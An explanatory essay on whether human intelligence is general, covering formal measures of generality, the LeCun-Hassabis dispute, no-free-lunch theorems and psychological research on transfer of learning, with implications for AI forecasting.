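# How general human intelligence is and why it matters for AI forecasts

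## What does it mean to call a mind general?

Someone who has trained as a plumber can usually learn algebra, given a teacher and some months. But the same person cannot instantly multiply two ten-digit numbers, as any computer can. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* (2024) describes how people do such calculations in steps and must hold each partial result in memory until they need it. Practice helps only to a limited extent. At a world championship for mental calculators in 2004, competitors had fifteen minutes to do ten multiplications of eight-digit numbers, and the winner got eight right.

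Whether the plumber's mind counts as general depends on what "general" means. General intelligence usually means the ability to learn a wide range of fields without being born or built with special preparation for each one. A field, or domain, is a body of tasks that share knowledge and methods, such as chess, algebra or medical diagnosis. Psychologists have studied general intelligence for more than a century, and computer scientists took it up because many of them hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the human range of abilities. It matters to AI forecasters because, if one ability makes people competent in most fields, a machine that acquires it could become capable, and dangerous, in many fields at about the same time. If competence has to be acquired one field at a time, forecasters would expect abilities closer to the "jagged" ones that the *International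 AI Safety Report 2026* finds in current systems, which match experts on some tasks and fail at others. They would then watch particular fields for danger.

### Four meanings of the word

In the plainest sense, the generality of a mind or machine is the number of different tasks it can do now. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) use the word in roughly this way in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, and treat generality as a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out their five levels. At the first, an agent masters a single game and cannot transfer its skill even to a closely related one. At the second, it masters a family of similar tasks, such as board games; at the third, several families that make different mental demands; at the fourth, most human cognitive fields; and at the fifth, all of them. Any such count depends on how well a task must be done, so a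 person who plays some chess, cooks a little and speaks basic French could be credited with three skills or none.

Before the training, though, the plumber could not fix a pipe. He could only learn to, and many people mean this ability to learn when they call humans general. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate the difference by asking whether a young child, who learns quickly but can do very little, is as intelligent as an adult. They answer that the two views of intelligence differ over whether an agent must handle a task immediately or may first spend time learning it.

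Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions of AGI along the same line, into AI that can do tasks and AI that can learn to do them. They find people running the two together when they talk about humans. Sometimes the claim is that an average educated adult can plan, move about, reason in the abstract and so on. Sometimes it is that humans can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. (Goldfeder and colleagues deny that either makes humans general, and one of them, Yann LeCun, is in dispute over this with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.)

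This kind of generality depends on how much help and experience a mind needs to learn a new task, as well as on how many tasks it can learn. *Physical AI* (2026) counts demonstrations, feedback and manual adjustments among the resources a machine uses to take on a new task, so doing many jobs does little to make a robot general if it needs a team of engineers for each new one. The AI researcher François Chollet goes further and defines intelligence by how efficiently a learner acquires skill.

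Theoretical computer science has a far more demanding definition, under which a general mind does well in every computable environment, meaning every situation that a computer program could in principle simulate. No person or physical machine can meet this standard, which serves as an ideal.

Psychologists often use "general" in another sense, to refer to the general factor, or g. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and g is a statistical summary of that pattern. It describes differences between people. If everyone could learn everything equally well, g would vanish because there would be no differences to correlate, but each person could still learn as wide a range of things as ever. A high score on g also doesn't guarantee that someone does well on every kind of task. *I.G.* (Hernández-Orallo,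 2018) points out that the score doesn't show whether a person succeeded at many tasks while systematically failing a particular few.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter gave the ideal its best-known formula. They first define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then make each part of that definition exact.

The agent and the environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. In one of their examples someone tosses two coins again and again, and the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up and earns a reward for each correct guess. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess 1. With biased coins it may not be, and a good player notices the bias after a while and switches. Almost any game, test or practical problem fits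 this frame. An agent's universal intelligence is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and picks the next action;
- $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1;
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$;
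- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen reference computer;
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the resulting score.

The agent's score is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all environments. An environment's weight halves with each extra bit of complexity, so one with a ten-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a twenty-bit description about one in a million.

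Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward the use of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A polynomial can fit the same four numbers and give 58 as the next, but that answer would count as wrong on an intelligence test.

The formula gives IBM's chess computer Deep Blue a very low score, because it gets a high reward in one rather complex environment and next to nothing in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which action has brought a reward after which observation would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter are not sure that humans would score well either, because much of the human brain handles information from the human senses. They wonder whether some learning algorithms might score higher than people.

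No one can calculate the score, because being certain of $K(\mu)$ requires knowing that no shorter program does the same job. Some shorter programs keep running, and no general method can determine which of them will ever stop. This is the halting problem, and *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives it as the reason that universal intelligence is incomputable. At best, a tester could try the agent in a random sample of environments and weight the results, roughly as Legg and Hutter suggest.

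The choice of reference computer raises a worse difficulty. Changing it alters every $K(\mu)$ by at most a fixed number of bits, and Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference computer was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without this restriction, a suitable choice can bring any computable policy arbitrarily close to the top score. A suitable choice can also push AIXI, the theoretical agent that Hutter had designed to be the best possible, arbitrarily close to the bottom. They called the measure "entirely subjective". Some of the reference computers in their proofs are contrived, but they saw no agreed way to pick out a natural one.

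The measure is also less broad than it sounds. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the environments below 100 bits determine nearly the whole score. A person who scored poorly could still be able to learn both plumbing and algebra, so the measure does little to settle how general people are in the everyday sense.

### Separating generality from capability

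An agent with a limited brain or computer cannot solve every task, so nothing would be general if generality required that. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) therefore judge generality by whether an agent solves the whole range of tasks up to some level of difficulty.

They begin by giving every task a difficulty, $h$. It can come from the task itself, such as the size of a maze or the number of items to remember, or from how many other agents fail at it. Then they plot $\psi(h)$, the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that the agent solves. Capability, $\Psi$, is the area under this curve. Generality depends on how tightly the successes pack together at the easy end:

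$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh \qquad M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh \qquad S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2} \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

$M$ grows when the agent's successes are on harder tasks. $S$ is the spread, which is zero when the agent solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it. Generality, $\Gamma$, is $1/S$.

Two agents attempt a set of tasks whose difficulties run evenly from 0 to 10. Agent A solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above, while agent B solves half of the tasks at each difficulty. Both solve half of the set and have a capability of 5. For A, $M$ is 12.5, so the spread is $\sqrt{25 - 25} = 0$ and generality is infinite. For B, $M$ is 25, so the spread is $\sqrt{50 - 25} = 5$ and generality is 0.2. An agent C that solved only the harder half of the tasks would have even lower generality.

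| Agent | Tasks solved | Capability | $M$ | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all up to difficulty 5, none above | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite |
| B | half at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| C | none up to difficulty 5, all above | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

A counts as more general because its failures depend only on difficulty. If A solves a task, we can be confident that it will solve every easier one. B fails some tasks that are easier than others it solves, so something besides difficulty must affect its results. B might be specialised, for example excellent at algebra but unable to change a tap washer. It might also be guessing, since someone who flips a coin and is right half the time at every level of difficulty has the same curve. A low generality score therefore doesn't prove specialisation.

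An agent that scores on more tasks can still be the less general one. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe two agents with the same average mark on six tasks. The first earns some marks on all six, while the second fails two outright. When the questions are sorted by difficulty, however, the first is erratic at every level, and it gets every question in one of four subject areas wrong. The second is reliable on easy questions and does worse on hard ones. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) make the same point about language models in *On the Measure of a Model*. Two models with equal averages may fail in different places, in which case the average is a poor guide to how they will do on a harder or easier set of tasks.

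Capability and generality can also vary independently in real data. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 mazes of varying difficulty to 496 people, the correlation between the two was 0.03, and about 13% of them did relatively worse on the easy mazes than on the hard ones. Some individuals were very general even though no single factor explained more than about an eighth of the variation in scores, which illustrates how different this measure is from g. In another test, 48 people and 12 computer programs completed sequences of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard sequences of the kind they were built for and missed simple ones of other kinds.

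This measure covers only the tasks that the tester chose, so a chess program tested only on chess problems could score as perfectly general. A system that solved every trivial task and nothing else could too, which is why capability has to be considered alongside generality. As *Physical AI* notes, generality is always relative to a stated scope, a standard of performance and a budget of resources. The 2021 experiments also tested what the agents could already do rather than how they learn. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think the method could extend to learning, but the difficulty of a task would then depend on how much help the learner gets and what it has already mastered.

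*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) addresses part of the problem of scope by rating questions on 19 dimensions and drawing a separate curve for each. It defines a model's ability on a dimension as the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time, when the other demands are lower. One of Meta's Llama models scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science on a scale from 0 to 5. Separate scores show where a system is strong, which a single score for generality cannot do.

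### Transfer and narrow systems

Being able to learn many fields is different from getting better at one field by studying another, which psychologists call transfer. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, define near transfer as improvement in a closely related field, as when algebra helps with geometry, and far transfer as improvement in a field that is only loosely related, as when algebra helps with Chinese. They admit that the distinction is qualitative and that some cases are ambiguous, though most are easy to classify. In a common memory exercise, people watch a series of items and respond whenever one matches the item shown two places earlier. It would be near transfer if this practice helped them match items three places back, and far transfer if it raised their scores on an IQ test. A person could learn plumbing and algebra equally well without any far transfer, by learning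 each from scratch.

A narrow system is an AI that is competent in only one or a few fields, however skilled it is in them. Deep Blue was a narrow system when it beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Legg and Hutter observe that if someone had changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, but Deep Blue would have been useless until its engineers reworked it.

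## Do the problems people cannot solve show that human intelligence is specialised?

No one now plays chess as well as the best programs. In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis disagreed publicly about whether failures like this show that human intelligence is not general. LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there was no such thing as general intelligence and that people's belief in their own generality was "simply an illusion". Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ideal of doing well in every computable environment. He called brains "extremely general". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (2025) quotes both men.

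LeCun had held this view for some time. In a lecture at Columbia University, he called humans "highly specialized" (Currin, 2024, *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). He explained more fully on the podcast, as quoted in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), that people are general only across the problems they can imagine, and that there are many they cannot imagine. In February 2026 he and three colleagues published a longer argument for this view.

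### The case that people are specialised

Goldfeder and colleagues first argue that calling humans general is circular. Whether the claim rests on what humans can do or on what they can learn, the tasks come from human life, so it is no surprise that humans do well on them. This is a fair criticism of anyone who defines generality as the human range of abilities. It is weaker against a definition that doesn't mention humans, such as the ability to learn a wide range of fields, because whether people have that ability is a question of fact.

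They also think evolution has shaped people for the skills that survival required. Their evidence is Moravec's paradox, which is that computers struggle with things people find easy, such as walking, but do well at things people find hard, such as chess. LeCun made the same point on the podcast, saying that computers mastered calculus decades ago but robots still can't do what any cat can. The paradox is good evidence that people have specialised abilities for moving and seeing, but it doesn't show that they have no general ability to learn. Our distant ancestors had no use for calculus, yet students learn it, if slowly. A mind that was excellent at walking and had a weaker ability to learn almost anything would show the same pattern.

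Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people adapt remarkably well, but only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. He loses to programs that are not particularly difficult to write, so in their view he is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun attributes his losses to the brain's limited memory, which can't hold enough positions to search possible continuations as a computer does. Goldfeder and colleagues add that many animals can do things people can't, such as finding their way by echo.

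Carlsen's defeats by computers show the limits of human skill at chess, not how many fields people can learn. An agent that solves every task up to a moderate difficulty and none beyond it is perfectly general by the measure of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. Chess is also an awkward example for a claim about evolved abilities, because people didn't evolve to play it. If the evolved range includes chess, medicine and advanced mathematics, it is very wide, and if it doesn't, people regularly learn things outside it. Goldfeder and colleagues can answer that people don't reach a high level outside that range, but they would then be using the performance of machines to define "high".

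The case for specialisation is stronger for tasks that take little computation. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by the school method takes about a hundred single-digit multiplications, while a common kind of image-recognition program performs billions of operations to identify one photograph. If we rank tasks by the number of steps they take, people fail at some of the easiest and succeed at some very hard ones, so they would score low for generality on Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure. If we rank the same tasks by how many people fail at them, people's successes and failures fit the ranking much better, but that is partly because the ranking is itself based on human performance.

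### Counting the possible problems

The paper's broadest argument is that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions, where a function is a rule that gives an answer for every possible input. Goldfeder and colleagues don't calculate this fraction, though the calculation is short.

Suppose a doctor decides whether to operate by asking $n$ yes-or-no questions. Two questions have four possible sets of answers. A complete rule must say "operate" or "don't operate" for each of the four, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible rules. In general there are $2^n$ sets of answers and $2^{2^n}$ rules. A memory of $B$ bits has only $2^B$ possible states, and each state can stand for at most one rule, so

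$$\text{share of rules that the memory can hold} \le \frac{2^B}{2^{2^n}} = 2^{B-2^n}$$

To be able to hold any rule whatever, the memory needs at least $2^n$ bits.

| Questions | Sets of answers | Possible rules | Memory needed to hold any rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 bits |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion | 32 bits |
| 60 | about $1.15 \times 10^{18}$ | $2^{2^{60}}$ | about 144 petabytes |
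| 300 | about $2 \times 10^{90}$ | $2^{2^{300}}$ | more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe |

If a brain can store $10^{15}$ bits, it can hold at most one in $2^{1.15 \times 10^{18}}$ of the possible rules for 60 questions, a number about 350 million billion digits long. A machine with a hundred times as much memory hardly does better, since the corresponding number is still more than 300 million billion digits long. A large data centre could store 144 petabytes, enough to hold any single rule for 60 questions, but ten more questions would require 1,024 times as much storage. At 300 questions, no physical machine could store enough.

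This calculation shows that human intelligence isn't universal. But a chimpanzee, a chess program and a data centre all fall short in the same way, so we can't use it to judge whether people are narrow compared with other minds.

Almost all of these rules are also useless. They have no pattern, and the shortest way to state one is to list its answers in full. A formula in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) shows that at most one in 512 strings of any given length can be shortened by ten bits or more. No doctor would want to learn a rule like that, and no one could work it out from a sample of patients. LeCun is right that we can't picture these problems one by one, but we can count them and prove things about them.

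### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which they take to mean that no single learning method works best on every problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example small enough to check by hand. You eat oatmeal every morning and predict, from the previous days, whether today's will be tasty (T) or not (N). Over three days there are eight possible histories. The table shows how many wrong predictions are made by someone who always expects tasty oatmeal, and by someone who guesses "tasty" on the first day and then expects each day to be like the day before.

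| History | Errors if you always predict "tasty" | Errors if you predict "same as yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

Each method is right every time in one history, wrong every time in another, wrong once in three others and wrong twice in the remaining three. Any other method would have the same overall record, including one that predicts the opposite of whatever happened the day before. Averaged across all the histories, every method is right half the time, the same as tossing a coin.

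The result depends on giving all eight histories equal weight. After two tasty mornings, TTT and TTN are still equally likely, so the first two mornings give no evidence about the third. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that assuming equal weights amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. David Wolpert, who proved the first of these theorems, doesn't believe that the world is like this either. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he describes the equal weighting as a mathematical tool. But he warns that preferring one method to another requires assuming that it suits the problems that actually arise, not just that some problems are more likely than others.

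Experience alone can't justify this assumption. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that choosing a learning method because it worked on past problems is itself a learning problem, to which the same theorem applies. They imagine a population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule for responding to 19 possible situations. Each day one situation arises, and the creatures that respond wrongly die. If the first generation contains every possible rule in equal numbers, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Evolution can produce good learners only if some rules are more common than others from the start, as they would be if nature produced simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones.

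So every mind that learns successfully must have a bias, including the human mind. Hassabis concedes that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. How general a mind is depends on how many fields its bias can serve, and so on how much structure those fields share. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, explains the exact condition for search problems. All search methods perform equally well on average only if the problems are equally likely and shuffling the values in any one of them always produces another problem in the set. Someone looking for the lowest point in a range of hills, for example, relies on neighbouring points having similar heights. Shuffling the heights would produce something that is no longer a range of hills, so a set made up only of ranges of hills fails the condition. Igel and Toussaint report that the problems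 people meet in practice are also unlikely to satisfy it.

Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them as images and trained networks designed for computer vision on them. The networks learned real patterns in the tables, even though the tables have no spatial structure. The researchers could explain most of this performance by how far the trained networks could be compressed, which suggests that much of it came from a preference for simple patterns. They found a similar preference in language models, even before any training. These were artificial networks, so the results don't establish what bias the brain has, but they show that a system designed for one field can be useful in very different ones.

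A general learner doesn't have to fall far behind the specialists either, at least if computing is free. Imagine a forecaster who consults several specialists, trusts each to some degree at the start, and shifts trust towards those who predict well. Score every prediction by $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability given to what actually happened, so that guessing at a coin toss costs one bit. Ebtekar and colleagues use a standard result,

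$$L_{\text{mixture}} - L_i \le \log_2 \frac{1}{w_i}$$

where $L_{\text{mixture}}$ is the forecaster's total loss, $L_i$ is the total loss of specialist $i$, and $w_i$ is the forecaster's initial trust in that specialist. With eight specialists and equal trust, the right-hand side is $\log_2 8 = 3$. However many predictions they all make, the forecaster ends up at most three bits behind the best specialist, the cost of guessing at three coin tosses.

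Solomonoff induction extends this idea to every possible program, with more initial trust in shorter ones. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that it is competitive with any learner a computer could run, although it can lag well behind specialised methods that use background information. It is also impossible to compute. Real minds have limited time and energy, which gives Goldfeder and colleagues a better argument than the theorem. They observe that a learner who divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. But people don't need to learn infinitely many tasks, and tasks that share structure can take less energy to learn together. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several related tasks can help.

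### Is the brain a Turing machine?

Hassabis also wrote that brains and the large AI models known as foundation models are approximate Turing machines, and so could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a fixed table of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. A patient person with a pencil and unlimited paper could do this by following the program line by line.

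Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that this is obvious even for idealised brains, and object that real brains have finite time, memory and attention. A person who carried out one step every second for 80 years, without sleeping, would complete about 2.5 billion steps, which an ordinary computer processor can do in about a second.

Turing-completeness is also too common to be a sign of general intelligence. Deep Blue ran on computers that were Turing-complete in the same approximate sense as people, but it couldn't play draughts. And a person can follow a program without being able to discover it, just as a clerk can fill in a tax form by following the instructions without having learned tax law.

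Hassabis was more persuasive when he turned to what people have done. He found it amazing that humans invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. People also invented computers, which supply much of the time and memory that brains lack, and made the programs that beat Carlsen. Whether those programs count for or against human generality depends on whether we are judging the unaided brain or people with the tools they make.

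### Generality as a matter of degree

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, accept that human intelligence is not universal. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that generality "admits of degrees". A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can descend for miles, but neither could survive in the other's place. People have no instinct for flying or deep diving, but they have designed machines that carry them faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale.

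Game-playing programs also differ in how general they are. Deep Blue could play only chess. The methods behind AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, also produced excellent chess, and a version of the same algorithm did well at Atari video games. These methods still couldn't handle everyday tasks such as shopping, but they were more general than Deep Blue.

Some problems would defeat even a mind far more general than ours. A cryptographic hash function scrambles text into a string of fixed length. It is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to run a good one backwards. Suppose someone picks 512 random bits, publishes their 512-bit hash and asks for the original bits. There are about $10^{154}$ possibilities, and even the best known general method for a quantum computer would take around $10^{77}$ steps. If the function is as secure as cryptographers believe, no mind that fits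 in the universe could find the answer by reasoning. Yet the person who chose the bits can write a tiny program that prints them, because the program already contains the answer. People and mice would both fail at this task and the program would succeed, so failing at it is poor evidence that human intelligence is specialised.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't measure these degrees, because they have no formal way to count challenges and environments. Instead they illustrate what more general learning might be like. Alice moves to a new town and memorises the routes to her office and the shops, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can reach places she has never been and find ways around traffic. Beth's method works because all her journeys use the same streets. The map would be useless if someone rearranged the streets every night, as the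 no-free-lunch theorem in effect assumes.

### What is verbal and what is factual

Much of this dispute is about the word "general". Both sides accept that people learn medicine, plumbing and advanced mathematics, and neither thinks they could learn every computable task in practice. Goldfeder and colleagues say people can quickly learn a wide range of things, but won't call this ability general because the range has limits. LeCun expects machines to eventually surpass people in every field where people are intelligent. In *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a LessWrong discussion, one reader remarks that such machines would meet most people's definition of AGI, and another suggests that a reasonable version of LeCun's complaint would be purely about terminology.

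The factual disagreement is about how much different fields have in common. Designing a bridge and diagnosing an illness, for example, might both depend on the same abilities, such as building a mental model of how something works and using it to plan. If so, a mind that gets better at those abilities will learn many fields more easily, and an AI that excels in one field may be close to excelling in others. But if each field mostly needs its own methods, progress in one will help little with the others. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialists to do better where performance matters most, and predict that an AI that can both predict how proteins fold and fold laundry is very unlikely to beat the best specialist at either task. Whether they are right depends on how much the two tasks share and how much extra computing the generalist can use, neither of which follows from the number of possible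 functions.

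## Does learning in one field improve thinking in another?

If different fields have much in common, learning one should make another easier. Many nineteenth-century teachers defended Latin and geometry as exercise for the mind, expecting a pupil who learned to reason in one subject to reason better in all of them. In 1901 the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth published experiments that cast doubt on this. In one, people got better at estimating the areas of rectangles with practice, but much of the improvement disappeared when the experimenters changed the size or shape of the figures.

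Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, give the example of calculus. Analytic geometry should help a student learn it, because the subjects overlap, but there is no clear reason why Latin sentence structure should. The theory predicts that near transfer will be common and far transfer rare. Everyday life supplies plenty of near transfer. Someone who can cook spaghetti bolognese has a head start on chicken pasta, as Sala and Gobet (2017) point out in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*

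The prediction is only as precise as the definition of "element". Sala and colleagues count shared ideas as well as shared appearances, but any two fields share some idea if we describe them abstractly enough. Surgery and plumbing, for example, both involve stopping leaks. To test the theory fairly, researchers have to list the shared elements before the experiment. Transfer also depends on whether learners can recognise an idea in a new setting.

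### Noticing an analogy and using it

Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied this in experiments published in 1980 and 1983. They asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so they meet at the tumour. Only about 10% of people thought of it unaided.

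Other people first read a story about a general attacking a fortress. Mines on every road would explode under a large force, so he split his army into small groups, which took different roads and arrived together. About 30% of these readers then solved the tumour problem. When the experimenters said that the story might help, about 75% solved it.

The hint contained nothing about rays or tumours, so the rise from 30% without it to 75% with it comes from people who could use the analogy but hadn't noticed it. About 10% solved the problem without a story, so the story helped about 65 in every hundred people who had the hint and about 20 in every hundred who didn't. In the later experiments, people who compared two stories with the same structure noticed the connection more often than people who read only one.

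How far apart are a fortress and a tumour? Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued in 2002 that researchers disagreed about far transfer partly because they had no common way to measure distance. They proposed six dimensions for a change of context:

- the field of knowledge;
- the physical place;
- the time since learning;
- the purpose, such as schoolwork or play;
- the social setting, such as working alone or in a group;
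- the form of the task, such as writing or speech.

Three more dimensions describe what a person carries over. The first is whether the skill is a fixed procedure or a broad principle. The second is whether the improvement is in speed, accuracy or choice of approach. The third is whether the person only has to carry out a procedure or must also remember it and recognise that it applies.

By this scheme, the fortress story is far from the tumour problem only in its field of knowledge. People read both in the same room, a few minutes apart, and most still missed the connection until someone pointed it out. An analogy from a book read years earlier would presumably be harder to notice. But an engineer who works on a problem for months has many more chances to notice an analogy than a volunteer in a short experiment.

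### Arithmetic in the market and at school

Transfer can also fail within one field when the context changes. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (2025), Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 schoolchildren in Delhi with no selling experience. Nearly all the working children also attended school or had attended for years.

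In the first study, researchers posed as customers and bought unusual quantities of two goods from each of 201 children in Kolkata. A customer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, then pay the 37 rupees with a 200-rupee note. In each of three purchases, at least 95% of the children had the right answer by their second try, and most worked it out in their heads. The researchers then revealed who they were and gave the children some school problems. Only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit on paper, though most had stayed in school long enough to learn how.

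The next two studies, both in Delhi, compared working children with schoolchildren.

| Task | Working children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Written division (second study) | 15% | 56% |
| Three purchases, real for working children and pretend for schoolchildren (second study) | 96–99% | 51–69% |
| Five imaginary purchases, paper allowed (second study) | 76% | 96% |
| Spoken subtraction and division, paper allowed (third study) | 45% | 59% |
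| Word problem about shopping, no paper, first attempt (third study) | 36% | 1% |

The schoolchildren's scores in the pretend market overstate how well they would do in a real one, because they could use paper and take as long as they liked. When Banerjee and colleagues took away the paper and set a time limit in the third study, only 10% of the schoolchildren gave the right change, compared with 85% of the working children in real sales.

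The researchers tested several other explanations. Offering money to the working children, or gifts to the schoolchildren, made no detectable difference. Encouraging the working children, or starting them on market problems, made them less anxious but no more accurate at subtraction. Hints to round the numbers or imagine a sale didn't help either. Banerjee and colleagues think the main cause is that the two groups had learned different methods. Many working children simplified their sums by rounding, for example by turning 11 × 43 into 10 × 43 plus another 43. Schoolchildren relied on written procedures they had only half mastered, and some added the same number repeatedly instead of multiplying.

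The paper's title is a little too strong, however. Schoolchildren with pen and paper solved almost all the imaginary purchases, so they could apply school arithmetic to shopping if they had time. Putting the same numbers in a concrete setting raised working children's scores only from 64% to 72%. The children were also not randomly assigned to school or work, and the schoolchildren were on average a full grade ahead. Even so, among the working children, those still at school did almost twice as well on abstract problems as those who had left, but no better on the shopping problem. Their lessons seem to have helped them mainly with the kind of problem they had practised in class.

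### Training memory, music and video games

Many psychologists hoped to avoid this difficulty by training an ability that all fields use. They favoured working memory, which holds and manipulates information for a short time. If reading, algebra and chess all depend on it, enlarging it should help with all three. Companies now sell brain-training exercises to schools, older people and athletes. In 2014 scientists wrote in an open letter that there was no compelling evidence that brain games reduced or reversed cognitive decline. According to *Do “Brain Training” Programs Work*, 133 scientists and therapists replied in their own letter that December, agreeing that advertisers often exaggerated but maintaining that some programmes improved everyday life.

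Sala and colleagues tried to settle the question with a second-order meta-analysis, which averages the results of earlier meta-analyses. They used 14 meta-analyses covering 332 samples and 21,968 participants. Four examined whether training working memory improved performance on other memory tasks. The other ten, with 233 of the samples, examined far transfer from memory exercises, video games, music lessons, chess lessons and games that involve physical exercise. The outcomes included reasoning, language and speed of thought.

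They measured each result as an effect size, the difference between two groups divided by the spread of scores:

$$g = \frac{\text{gain of trained group} - \text{gain of control group}}{\text{standard deviation of scores before training}}$$

IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points. If a trained group gained 5 points and a control group gained 2, the effect size would be $3/15 = 0.2$, which psychologists consider small.

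| Average effect | Far transfer | Memory training on other memory tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All trials, uncorrected | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Corrected for publication bias | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Active control groups only | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Active control groups only, corrected for publication bias | 0.00 | 0.19 |

An active control group does another engaging activity while the trained group trains. A control group that does nothing shows how much people improve just by taking a test twice, but its members get no extra attention from the experimenters and don't expect to become smarter. In Sala and Gobet's earlier review, music lessons had an effect of 0.25 when the comparison children did nothing special and 0.03 when they did another activity. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from something other than music.

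Publication bias arises when journals and researchers favour striking results. A trial with 20 people in each group can be wrong by about 0.3 through chance alone, so if the training does nothing, only a lucky trial will look impressive. If the unlucky ones stay in a drawer, the small trials that reach print will show large effects. Sala and colleagues looked for this pattern by fitting a line through the results:

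$$g_i = b_0 + b_1 \times SE_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the effect in trial $i$ and $SE_i$ is its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, which is smaller in larger trials. The intercept $b_0$ estimates the effect that a trial with no chance error would find. Suppose three trials have standard errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and effects of the same sizes. The average effect is 0.2, but the line through the three points reaches zero when the standard error is zero, so the corrected estimate is zero. If this test found evidence of a real effect, Sala and colleagues usually switched to a version that uses the square of the standard error. If the line gave implausible answers, they estimated how many unfavourable trials were missing and added estimated results for them.

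These corrections involve judgement. Small trials can have larger effects for reasons other than bias, such as closer supervision, and a fitted line can't tell the difference. When Sala and colleagues found no evidence of an effect, their rule was generally to use the estimate closest to zero. For music lessons with active controls, the corrected estimates ran from −0.10 to −0.20, so they used the uncorrected estimate of −0.02. A rule like this makes the final figures look more uniform than the trial results.

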